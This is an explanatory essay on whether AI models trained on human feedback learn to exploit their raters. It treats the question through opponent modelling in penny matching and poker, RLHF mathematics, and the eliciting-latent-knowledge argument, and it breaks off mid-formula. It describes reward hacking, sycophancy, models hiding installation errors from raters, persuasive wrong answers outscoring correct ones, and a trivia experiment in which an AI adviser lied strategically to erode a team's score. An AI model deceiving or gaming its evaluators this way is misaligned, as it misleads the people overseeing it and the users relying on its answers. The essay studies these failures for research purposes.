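# Whether AI models learn to exploit the habits and blind spots of their human evaluators

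## Training on human judgement, and the terms for playing against an opponent

Developers train AI models partly on human judgement. People called raters compare a model's outputs and record which they prefer, and the training then makes outputs of the preferred kind more likely. Raters have habits, get tired and miss things, so a model trained on their approval can end up producing what they tend to approve instead of what the developers asked them to look for. How often that happens is an empirical question. A harder question is whether a model ever learns anything about its raters, or only happens to produce outputs they approve.

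A much-cited early example is a simulated robot hand that a team from OpenAI and DeepMind was training to grasp an object in 2017. Raters watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked closer to success. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, where it appeared to be holding it. Amodei, Christiano and Ray, who described the case in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth. They wrote of "policies that trick the evaluators", but the hand never observed an evaluator. It tried movements, and the ones that looked like a grasp earned more reward.

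### From preference labels to a trained model

Christiano, Leike and colleagues set out the method that same year in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task and then compared clips one to two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. They could prefer one clip, call the two equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. The researchers fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the agent on the function's predicted rewards. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took under an hour of work.

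For language models, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey it for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and Lambert (2025) gives the same order of steps in a textbook with the same title. The process starts from a language model that can already follow instructions because it has trained on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, a model is called a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible output a probability, and this starting model is the reference policy.

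The model produces two or more outputs for the same prompt, and a rater records which is better, creating a preference label. The label is relative, so as Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, just better than the others.

The developers then use the labels to train a reward model, usually a language model with a new final layer that gives a single number for each prompt and output. The link between those numbers and the labels is the Bradley-Terry formula:

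P(y preferred to y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y and y′ are the two outputs, and r is the reward. The logistic function σ turns the difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73% for the higher-reward output, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts r until these probabilities fit the recorded labels as well as possible. Adding ten to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences.

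Suppose that raters pick the longer of two equally correct answers 60% of the time. Under the formula, a reward model that picks up on length will turn this mild preference into a reward gap of about 0.4 in favor of every longer answer.

In the last step an optimisation algorithm changes the policy so as to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy)

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and is zero when the two are identical. The number β sets how heavily this movement is penalised, so a large β keeps the model near its starting point and a small one leaves it freer to increase its reward. Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may move far from the reference policy and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. Lambert considers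 some of this over-optimisation unavoidable, since the reward is a learned stand-in for what people want.

In the usual recipe for language models, the reward model scores the outputs during this last step, and no rater looks at them. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the optimisation.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Developers also train models against automatic checks, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right, and they use AI models to write some of the preference labels. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. The term "evaluator" therefore covers raters, users, reward models and graders (automated processes that score outputs). The conclusions an experiment supports depend heavily on which of these it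 used.

### What developers want, what raters approve and what the reward model predicts

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities that are often all called "reward". The intended standard is what the developers want an output judged on, such as whether a program works. Approval is the verdict that human raters give, often alone and under time pressure. The training reward is the easily obtained substitute that the optimiser uses, normally a reward model's prediction of approval.

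Wen and colleagues gave students ten minutes to judge each program written for a set of programming problems. The training reward was whether a program passed the two easiest tests, a rule the researchers designed to imitate how the students checked code. The students' verdicts correlated with one another at 0.63, with this rule at 0.59, and with actual correctness at 0.49. Training on such a reward pushes a policy toward satisfying the students' way of checking at least as much as toward writing working code.

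In the robot hand example, human approval diverged from the intended standard. Christiano and colleagues found a different failure when they trained an agent on the video game Pong and collected all the comparisons at the start instead of throughout training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys. Those tests used synthetic labels computed from the game's real score, so human misjudgement did not cause the failure. The learned reward function was wrong about play it had not seen. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) also distinguishes errors in the human feedback from errors that a reward model makes for other reasons, such as poor generalisation.

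Fresh labels on the agent's current behaviour will correct a reward model that generalises badly, but they won't help if the raters who supply them still can't judge depth. Wen and colleagues add that an exploit is less harmful if it works only on the training reward, because a person who recognises the bad output can reject it.

The gap between approval and the intended standard need not come from human failings such as haste or bias. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves results about a mathematical model of a rater who has the right goals and never tires, but sees only part of what happened. In the paper's example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages from a failed installation. A rater who sees no errors has to guess whether anything went wrong. If the guess is optimistic, RLHF rewards hiding the messages.

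More generally, when a given course of events always looks the same to the rater, RLHF favours the policy whose results look best. Lang and colleagues show that if this policy falls short of the truly best one, it must increase the rater's overestimate of its performance, sacrifice some actual performance to make a good impression, or both. The proof does not assume that the policy contains any representation of the rater.

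### The vocabulary of opponents

Game theorists have long studied how a player should play against an opponent with known weaknesses. An opponent model is a player's estimate of how another player behaves. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes it as a function that takes part of the past interaction and returns a prediction, such as the other player's next action. The model can be very crude. In one classic scheme from 1951, each player counts how often the other has made each move and assumes those frequencies will continue.

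A best response is the strategy with the highest payoff against a given opponent's strategy. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's winnings are the other's losses, equilibrium play guarantees at least a certain average payoff however well the opponent plays, called the value of the game. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the exploitability of a strategy as the difference between this value and the strategy's worst-case payoff, which is what it gets when the opponent plays a best response.

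Equilibrium play has zero exploitability, but against a weak opponent whose strategy never changes, it can forgo up to the whole extra amount a best response would have won (*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, 2026). Albrecht and Stone describe how early chess programs assumed a perfect adversary, until researchers noticed that real players have limits and that a program could do better by using them. However, a program that relies on a mistaken opponent model takes a different risk. Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026) explain in *StratFormer* that in poker, a best response to the wrong opponent can itself be highly exploitable.

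In training, the raters' way of labelling corresponds to the opponent's strategy, and the model can exploit it to the extent that some outputs win more approval than they merit. The analogy is loose, since raters are not trying to beat the model and the game is not zero-sum, but it explains one result of Lang and colleagues. If their idealised rater knew exactly what policy had produced the outputs, and reasoned perfectly about it, the gap between apparent and real performance would vanish. For example, a model would gain nothing by hiding an error message from a rater who already expected it to do so.

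The analogy also shows an ambiguity in the claim that a model "exploits its raters". Optimisation pushes the policy towards a best response to the reward model, which it can reach by trial and error. The closest thing to an opponent model here is the reward model, which the developers built and which sits outside the policy. The policy may also develop its own opponent model, but good results in the game don't show whether it has.

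### Three findings to keep apart

Reports of models exploiting their evaluators mix together three findings, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

Shared-bias fitting is the least demanding case. Outputs come to suit biases that most raters share, and the model need not represent any rater. To show it, a researcher has to find a feature, most obviously length, that raters reward even when the intended standard is held constant, and then show that training on their labels increases that feature. The bias has to be common because of averaging. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), which offers a hypothesis and no experiments, explains that quirks that are independent and centred on a stable preference fade as labels accumulate, while a persistent lean in one direction survives into the reward model.

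A model shows rater-conditional behaviour when its outputs change with signs of who is judging. Researchers can test for this by keeping the task the same and varying those signs, such as the evaluator's stated profession or politics. A change in the outputs doesn't by itself show exploitation, since a doctor and a ten-year-old should get different explanations of the same illness. Researchers must also check whether the tailored outputs do worse by the intended standard.

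Standard RLHF makes it harder for a policy to tailor its outputs to individual raters, because the reward r(x, y) doesn't take the rater's identity as an input. Labels from people with quite different tastes all go into one function. The policy can tailor its outputs to a rater only if something in the prompt reveals who the rater is, which is likely when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answers. Lambert lists whether one person should do both jobs as an open question. The concern is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

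Behaviour is belief-driven if changing the model's belief about what its evaluator rewards changes its outputs. "Belief" here means information that the model has taken in and that its outputs depend on; it doesn't imply inner experience. To test for this behaviour, a researcher would change only the belief, for example by training the model on documents that describe a grader's preferences, and keep the task and the real evaluator the same. A false belief provides the clearest test because if outputs move towards something the real evaluator has never rewarded, past reward for that feature cannot explain the change.

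High approval alone is not evidence for any of these. A model that has simply become better at its task also wins more approval, and only a separate measurement of the intended standard can rule that out. Even if approval is shown to rise while correctness stays the same, this shows only that evaluators err in the model's favour. Researchers have to vary the evaluator or the belief to learn how the model came to benefit.

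The robot hand example is reasonably consistent with shared-bias fitting. A flat picture hides depth from every viewer, and adding a few white lines fixed the problem. Nobody varied the evaluators, and the hand had no input that could have carried information about them.

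## Exploiting people in simple games: penny matching, poker and laboratory tasks

Unlike the robot hand, two machines that David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon built at Bell Labs in the 1950s recorded how their human opponents behaved. The machines played penny matching, in which two players secretly choose heads or tails each round and then show their choices. One player wins a penny if the choices match, and the other wins it if they differ. In equilibrium, each player chooses by tossing a fair coin, and anyone who does so breaks even on average against any opponent. A machine can therefore profit steadily only from people whose choices aren't random.

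Hagelbarger wrote in the abstract of *SEER, A SEquence Extrapolating Robot* (1956) that the telephone industry serves large numbers of people whose needs keep changing, so a computer that could adjust to them might be valuable.

### What the Bell Labs machines stored

In *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (2020), Breazu, Volovici and colleagues rebuilt both designs in software from the original descriptions. Hagelbarger's machine distinguished eight situations using three facts: whether it had won the round before last, whether it had then repeated or changed its choice, and whether it had won the last round. It kept a counter for each situation, adding one when repeating the previous choice would have won and subtracting one when changing would have won. The counter could not go above +3 or below −3, so older rounds soon stopped affecting it.

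The machine also recorded its results from the last two rounds in each situation. If it had lost both, it chose at random. If it had won one, it had a three-in-four chance of following the counter, and if it had won both, it always followed the counter.

Shannon's machine needed about half as many relays. It used the same eight situations, but from the human player's side, and for each one it stored whether the player had switched or stayed the last two times, which took 16 bits of memory in total. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) quotes the list from Shannon's memo, which includes "The player wins, plays the same, and loses." Suppose a player has just won with heads, played heads again and lost. If the player switched the last two times this happened, the machine predicts a switch to tails and plays tails itself. If the player switched only one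 of those times, it chooses at random.

Both machines had an opponent model in the strict sense, though a tiny one, and both returned to equilibrium play whenever the model had too little evidence behind it.

Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, according to Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game*. That is 53.3%, or a profit of about 6.5 pennies per hundred rounds. A machine that chose by coin toss would have won about 4,898 rounds. Hagelbarger's won 320 more, a difference of more than six standard deviations, so luck is not a plausible explanation. For Shannon's machine there is only a less precise claim that it "beat all comers", from a South China Morning Post review of a book by William Poundstone.

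The Bell Labs engineers also connected the two machines and let them play each other for several thousand games. Shannon's simpler machine won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues simulated ten matches and got almost the same result, an average of 55.8 to 44.2 after 100 rounds. Hagelbarger's machine was ahead in three of the ten matches after 50 rounds, when neither machine had much data, but it was behind in all ten by round 200. A third program, which searches the whole history for the longest earlier stretch that resembles the latest rounds, then beat Shannon's machine by 57.3 to 42.7. A machine that follows its opponent's patterns produces patterns of its own, which a better predictor can use.

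Tian and colleagues started from a theory of how people reason in such games. The simplest player expects the machine to repeat its last move and responds to that. A player one level up expects the machine to have anticipated this, and so on. In penny matching, the reasoning soon repeats itself, which leaves only four distinct rules for choosing the next move. Their program estimated which rule a player was using and how the player changed rules after a win or a loss, updating both estimates every round. It beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

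### The worked game

Suppose a player shows heads 60% of the time, with no other pattern, and the machine wins a penny when the choices match and loses one when they don't. If the machine always plays heads, its average profit is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 pennies a round, or about 20 pennies over 100 rounds. Equilibrium play would average 0 against the same player.

Always playing heads is also completely predictable. A player who notices will switch to tails and win every round. The machine then loses 1 a round, so after 20 more rounds it has lost all its profit from the first 100.

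The machine could hedge by playing heads with some probability q between a half and one. Write x for 2q − 1, which is 0 for a fair coin and 1 for always heads. The machine then earns 0.2x a round against the player with the habit and loses x a round to a player who has noticed that it favors heads. With q at 75%, for example, it earns 0.1 against the first and loses 0.5 to the second. Hedging reduces both the gain and the possible loss, but their ratio stays at one to five.

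The machine also has to find the habit before it can exploit it. A fair coin gives an average of 50 heads in 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of 5, so a player who shows 60 heads in 100 rounds is only two standard deviations above that average. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015) point out in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies* that it is easy not to lose at this game, but recognising that an opponent isn't random can be arbitrarily hard.

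### Allowing for a wrong model

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a way to use an opponent model without trusting it completely. Their method, the restricted Nash response, modifies the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play whatever beats you. You choose one strategy without knowing which case you face. Setting p to 0 gives ordinary equilibrium play, setting it to 1 gives a best response to the model, and values in between give a compromise.

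In the penny-matching example, the model is "heads 60% of the time". A free opponent will show tails every round if the machine leans towards heads at all. The machine's average payoff is therefore

p × 0.2x − (1 − p) × x = x × (1.2p − 1)

The bracket is positive only if p is greater than 1/1.2, or 5/6, so the machine gains on average from leaving equilibrium only if the chance that the player will go on following the model is more than about 83%. Above that value, the average gain grows with the lean towards heads, so the machine should play heads every time. Below it, any lean towards heads loses money on average, so the machine should toss a fair coin.

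The threshold is higher for weaker habits. For a player who shows heads with probability h, the same calculation gives p > 1/(2h). A player who shows heads 90% of the time is worth exploiting at a confidence above 56%, while one who shows heads 51% of the time is worth exploiting only above 98%.

The calculation is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the free opponent already knows the machine's strategy. Real people take time to notice that they are losing. A machine that detects when they change how they play, and then goes back to tossing a coin, would lose less than the formula gives.

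### What poker programs gain and risk

Penny matching involves a single decision, so profit and risk grow together. A poker player makes many different decisions, and some departures from equilibrium earn a lot at little risk. Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2014) write in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* that even experienced people frequently make exploitable mistakes, choosing moves that are never worth making. Johanson and colleagues tested their method on two-player Texas Hold'em and found that the resulting strategies still exploited an opponent's suspected tendency but were much more robust than best responses.

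The poker results from 2026 come mostly from Leduc Hold'em, a game with a six-card deck and two rounds of betting. It is small enough for researchers to compute exactly how much a strategy could lose. The opponents were scripts with built-in faults, not people.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* gives the clearest figures for the trade-off between exploiting an opponent and becoming exploitable. Against one opponent with a large deviation spread over many decisions, a restricted response with p at 0.5 gained 46% as much as a best response would have, but was only 6% as exploitable. In penny matching, a response that gained 46% as much would also have been 46% as exploitable.

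The program in that paper chooses p as it plays. It counts how often the opponent folds, calls or raises in each type of situation, and ignores a difference from equilibrium until a statistical test shows that it exceeds a set margin. It then builds a cautious model of the opponent, which assumes the smallest deviation consistent with the data, and computes restricted responses for several values of p. Before playing a response, it calculates the most that a perfect opponent could win against it, and discards the response if that amount exceeds a preset limit. A mistaken model can therefore reduce the program's profit but can't push its expected loss past the limit.

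Across 24 scripted opponents, the checked strategy earned 6.2 times as much as a rule that waits for firm proof before exploiting anyone. That rule never tried to exploit the 12 opponents whose faults were spread thinly. A program that immediately played a best response to its current estimate lost 0.66 chips a hand to one of them. Another program simply mixed best-response play with equilibrium play, using the same estimates and the same p. Its exploitability was 2.04, or 13.6 times the budget, compared with 0.15 for the checked strategy.

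Caen and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an opponent's moves and adjust to them. Its inputs include running counts of how often the opponent folds, calls and raises. Over 12 opponents, it won an average of 0.106 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) a hand more than equilibrium play won with the same cards. Its gain was 0.821 against one opponent that raised far too often, and without that opponent the average is about 0.04.

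The program did worse than equilibrium play against four of the 12 opponents, including a loss of 0.171 a hand against one that called slightly too often. It also lost 0.050 a hand against equilibrium play itself. As in the penny-matching calculation, exploiting a fault is worth the risk when the fault is large, but often not when it is small.

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) gave their program a full record of earlier hands against the same opponent. In Leduc poker, it won roughly 1.0 big blind a hand from weak opponents, against 0.5 for a comparison program that trained only against strong versions of itself and kept no record. In Kuhn poker, a smaller game with three cards, the figures were about 0.38 and 0.03.

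Those gaps could partly reflect the different training opponents, so the researchers also hid the record from the trained program. Its winnings fell by about half. Since only the information about who it was playing had changed, the drop is evidence that the program was modeling its opponents rather than using a strategy that happens to suit most weak players. However, the hand-written opponents never adapted to being exploited, which made relying on an opponent model much less risky.

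### Machines that learned a model of people

In the 2020 PNAS paper *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan recorded people doing a task and trained a neural network to predict their choices. They then trained a second program, the adversary, against this simulated person and had it play against real people.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two options that sometimes gave a reward. The adversary controlled when each option gave one, and its goal was to make people prefer a target option. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both, so it couldn't just reward the target more often. People still chose the target about 70% of the time. In the second task, people pressed a key for one symbol and held back for another, and the adversary ordered the symbols so that people made about a quarter more mistakes. The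 third was an investment game in which people chose how much money to entrust to the adversary and it chose how much to return. One version of the adversary learned to maximise its own earnings and another to split the money evenly, and both did well.

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent experiment in which the AI was an adviser. Seventy-five university students played 25 rounds of trivia in teams of three, with an AI assistant as a fourth member. Each student first answered alone. The team then saw everyone's answers, including the assistant's, discussed them, and divided "influence points" among the four members. A team scored the points it had given to members who answered correctly, so it did best by working out whom to trust.

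For the first ten rounds, the assistant gave the right answer 75% of the time. In the remaining 15, it tried to lower the team's score without the students' knowledge. The team would soon have stopped giving it points if it had lied every time, so it used a model of how each right or wrong answer would change the team's trust, simulated the coming rounds, and chose whether to lie in the current one. When it lied, it backed the answer of the student with the best record if that student was wrong in that round.

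The experiment compared attacks based on two models of trust. The first model came from psychology and treated trust as a running tally of the member's successes and failures. Scores fell among the 12 teams that faced this attack, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.12, where p here measures how easily chance could produce such a result). The second model was a small neural network trained on how people had divided their points. Scores fell significantly among the 13 teams that faced this attack (p < 0.01), and the difference between the two attacks was also significant (p < 0.05).

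The comparison between the two attacks is the more informative result, because any assistant that starts giving wrong answers will hurt a team that still trusts it, and the experiment had no group in which the assistant lied equally often but at random. The better predictor of people did more damage, which suggests that the model itself contributed, although the evidence is thin with 12 teams in one group and 13 in the other. The teams facing the neural network grew wary and gave steadily fewer points to the assistant's answers, but by then they had already lost points.

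The assistant also had advantages that an adviser would rarely have outside a trivia game. It knew which of the students' answers were right before choosing its own, and everyone learned the correct answer at the end of each round. Musaffar and colleagues replayed the games with language models dividing the points in place of the students. The attacks significantly lowered the scores of every language model they tested, even though the attacks relied on a trust model fitted to people.

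### How random people can be

All of these attacks need people to be predictable, and one set of experiments seems to show that they needn't be. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, Sundvall and Dyson (2022) had two groups of 40 people play rock-paper-scissors against a computer. In some blocks of 90 rounds the computer played randomly, so there was nothing to exploit. Earlier studies had found that people tend to repeat a choice that has just won and drop one that has just lost, but in these blocks the groups as a whole stayed or switched about as often as random players would after a win, a loss or a draw.

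Individually, only 9 to 11 of the 40 people in the first experiment, and 7 to 9 in the second, showed no detectable bias after any outcome. The researchers ran nine tests on each person, so chance alone would make up to about 40% of truly random players fail at least one, but over 70% of the participants did. Some people tended to stay after a loss and others to switch, so these habits largely cancelled out in the group average. A program that models one player at a time, as Shannon's did, could still use them.

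The computer in these blocks also ignored how people played, so they lost nothing by being predictable. It is hard to say how they would have played against a machine that exploited their habits. Earlier research found that people show fewer biases in competitive games that reward randomness than when someone simply asks them for a random sequence. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (2018) drew on that research to collect unpredictable choices from the public for physics experiments.

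*Predicting human-generated bitstreams using classical and quantum models* (2020) reports little such benefit. People who tried to be random while seeing their gains and losses against a predictor were about as predictable as people who just produced a sequence. Predictors could reach an average accuracy of about 64%, which would earn 0.28 a round in penny matching. Accuracy varied widely between people, and for a handful of them no predictor did better than chance.

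## Training against a rater, treated as a game

A rater who judges outputs the same way every time is an opponent with a fixed strategy, like the penny-matching player who shows heads 60% of the time. The best response to such a rater is to give the output that earns the most approval for each prompt. RLHF produces a softened best response, in which outputs that earn more reward become more likely but the KL penalty leaves the others some probability.

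### The optimised policy

Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't help. That is true only if r(x, y) − β log(new probability / reference probability) has the same value for every output, and solving for the new probability gives

new probability of y = reference probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β) ÷ Z

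Z is the sum of these products over all outputs, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) call this exponential tilting and treat it as an idealised form of RLHF. (Their β is the inverse of the one here.) A small β magnifies differences in reward, so optimisation is strong, and as β approaches zero the policy becomes an ordinary best response.

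Take an invented example in which a model's answers come in three kinds. Before training, 50% are correct, 40% are wrong and plain, and 10% are wrong and persuasive. Raters approve 70% of the correct answers, 30% of the plain wrong ones and 80% of the persuasive wrong ones. Suppose also that the reward model has learned these rates perfectly and uses them as rewards. The formula then gives:

| | Correct | Wrong, plain | Wrong, persuasive | Approval |
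|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 40% | 10% | 55% |
| β = 0.5 | 62% | 22% | 15% | 63% |
| β = 0.18 | 70% | 6% | 24% | 70% |
| β = 0.1 | 64% | 1% | 35% | 73% |
| β = 0.05 | 40% | 0% | 60% | 76% |

Mild optimisation mostly removes plain wrong answers, because raters are good at spotting them. Once those are nearly gone, the model can gain more approval only by replacing correct answers with persuasive wrong ones. Persuasive wrong answers score just 0.1 higher in approval, but training multiplies the ratio of persuasive wrong answers to correct ones by exp(0.1/β), which is 1.2 at β = 0.5 and 7.4 at β = 0.05. Accuracy peaks at about 70%, and when β is below about 0.06 the model is less accurate than it was before training. Approval keeps rising as β falls, so a developer who tracked only approval would see steady progress.

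None of this requires a model of the rater. The calculation uses only three approval rates and three starting shares, so the result is the same whether the raters were tired, rushed or impressed by confident prose. The persuasive wrong answers must already have a nonzero reference probability, though, because multiplying zero leaves it at zero.

Like the restricted Nash response, the KL penalty limits how far a player goes in exploiting an opponent. However, the penalty only keeps the policy near its starting point, whether or not that point is safe.

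### Why a policy might learn the rater anyway

A policy could still end up containing a model of the people who judge it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) make the best-known argument for this in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One component, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the AI carries out some plan. People watch the forecast and judge whether the diamond looks safe. Some plans would fool them, for example by putting up a screen that shows the diamond after a thief has taken it. The predictor has to account for the screen somehow to forecast the video.

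The developers therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on easy cases, where people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard ones.

Two very different reporters would do equally well on the easy cases. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and describes it in words. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video would mislead a person, and the training data exclude those cases because nobody can label them reliably.

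If the labellers ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits their labels better, because it reproduces the mistake. If they never do, the result depends on which reporter is easier to learn. The simulator needs a model of how people reason about the scene, whose size doesn't depend on the predictor. The translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's own, which may become harder as the predictor gets larger and represents the world less as people do, until at some point the simulator is the simpler of the two. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a predictor that works in terms of low-level physics. The translator would have to work up from fields to atoms, molecules and eventually bodies just to report how many people are in the room.

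The same reasoning applies to a language model trained on raters' approval of its answers. If it learned to predict what a rater would believe, it would have an opponent model in the game-theoretic sense. But this would be a model of people in general, so its answers might not change from one rater to another. An experiment that varied only the rater could therefore miss the opponent model.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an evaluation simulator as an agent whose answers match what the evaluator believes. They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every "robustly capable" agent is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between robustly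 capable agents may produce either an honest agent or an evaluation simulator.

These results are less worrying than they sound. "Robustly capable" means that the agent behaves optimally under every possible change to its environment, which no real model does. Whether an agent counts as an evaluation simulator also depends only on its answers. The first theorem therefore amounts to little more than the claim that an agent that is perfect at winning approval will give the answers that win approval, and it doesn't show how the agent works them out.

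### Objections to the argument

Christiano and colleagues raise two objections themselves. The first is that a penalty on complexity might favour the translator, because it needs only to locate the concepts a question is about, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. The second is that a penalty on computing time might also favour the translator, because it can reuse the predictor's work, while the simulator has to process the scene again from the human point of view. They answer the first by saying that the translator's complexity could grow without any obvious limit as the predictor grows. They are less sure about the second, and say that a cleverly chosen set of training questions might give the translator enough of an advantage.

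Their method counts any conceivable failure against a proposal, however unlikely. *ELK prize results* describes how the Alignment Research Center applied the same standard when it offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a translator would distinguish a real diamond from a picture of one and a simulator wouldn't. The counterexample was a simulator that varies its answers by picking at random among the situations a person would consider possible. This standard is reasonable for people who want a guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how often ordinary training produces a human simulator.

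Another objection is that training strengthens whatever computation produced the rewarded outputs, rather than searching all possible policies for the one with the highest reward. So a model that already represents facts about the world may keep using them, even if a human simulator would score slightly higher.

There is some evidence that models correct their supervisors' errors. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks tend to fit simple patterns first, and that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels avoid some of its mistakes. If the truth is a simple pattern for the model and the mistakes are scattered, the model may learn the truth. In a related experiment, described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers trained models to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt.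 Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity could usually still recover the right answer, so the training hadn't erased that information.

Harris and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this objection, which is that some mistakes are systematic. If raters reliably favour answers that agree with the user, a model can fit their ratings much better by learning that simple pattern. But this still isn't a reason to expect a human simulator, because "agree with the user" is far simpler than a model of human belief. A policy that follows this rule fits a bias the raters share without representing what any of them believes.

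A model can learn to use information about its evaluator. Harris and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to say whether a user's one-digit sum was right, with a simulated evaluator that also rewarded agreement with wrong sums. In one version, each prompt stated how easily swayed the evaluator was. When the researchers then described an evaluator that gave no credit for wrongly agreeing, a case they had left out of training, accuracy averaged 74% over nine runs, compared with 52% for models trained without the descriptions and 48% for models trained with shuffled ones. Even on this very easy task, three of the nine runs failed to learn the connection between the description and the reward. Ordinary RLHF prompts usually contain no such description.

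### Games between policies

Some researchers have turned preference training into an explicit game, though the raters aren't players in it. They use a game mainly because a group's preferences can form a cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives an example with three equal groups of raters. The first group ranks three outputs A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two-thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. No single reward function can represent this, since A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. A reward model will still produce a winner, but which output wins depends on which pairs happen to be in the data.

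*Nash Learning from Human Feedback (2023)* replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two outputs and gives the probability that raters prefer the first. Two policies play against each other, and each one's payoff is the probability that its output is preferred. In equilibrium, each policy wins at least half the time, on average, against any alternative. With the three equal groups, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each, as in rock-paper-scissors.

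In practice, training again includes a KL penalty, which softens both players' best responses. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty (2026)* identifies the result as a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics in which players choose better options more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best.

Stackelberg learning makes the game sequential. One policy, the Leader, produces an output, and a second policy, the Follower, sees it and tries to produce one that raters would prefer. The Leader does best with an output that is hard to improve on, while the Follower learns to revise. This helps a user who can ask for another answer. In the three-group example, a user whose favourite is A has a 70% chance of seeing it within three tries from the Nash policy, but is certain to see it if the Follower keeps responding to the previous output.

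Pásztor and colleagues trained a small language model this way, using a preference model fitted to human annotations. The Follower's revisions beat the Leader's first answers in 60.5% of comparisons, but the comparisons used a preference model's scores rather than human judgments.

Neither method removes the raters' mistakes, because the payoffs include them. In the earlier example with three kinds of answer, if raters prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one 55% of the time, and usually prefer both to a plain wrong answer, then the persuasive wrong answer beats each of the others more often than not. Without a KL penalty, the Nash policy and the Leader both give it every time, and the Follower has no better response, so accuracy is zero at both equilibria.

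Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, describe the Nash policy as resistant to exploitation by competing policies. That is correct, but it is a claim about whether another policy can win more comparisons, and the zero-accuracy policy passes that test perfectly. Pásztor and colleagues list as a key limitation that both approaches depend on an accurate, representative preference function. The Leader-Follower setup can also be used to search for comparisons that a preference model gets wrong, as Formenti, Agrawal and Garg do in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026).

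### Where the comparison with a game breaks down

Raters usually want the model to do well. A poker player whose opponent has found a weakness has reason to hide it or change tactics, but a rater who keeps approving persuasive errors may never learn that anything is wrong. But raters can also have competing interests. Cai and colleagues review work on people who misreport their preferences to pull the final model towards their own views. Those raters are players in a game, but they are competing with one another for influence over the model, not against the model itself.

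A bigger difference is that Shannon's machine recorded each choice its human opponent made, whereas the policy is usually trained against the reward model, whose scores may not match what the raters would approve.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy pushes such a score too far. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the humans. It labelled pairs of outputs, the researchers trained smaller reward models on those labels, and they then optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept going up. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

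gold score = d × (a − b log d)

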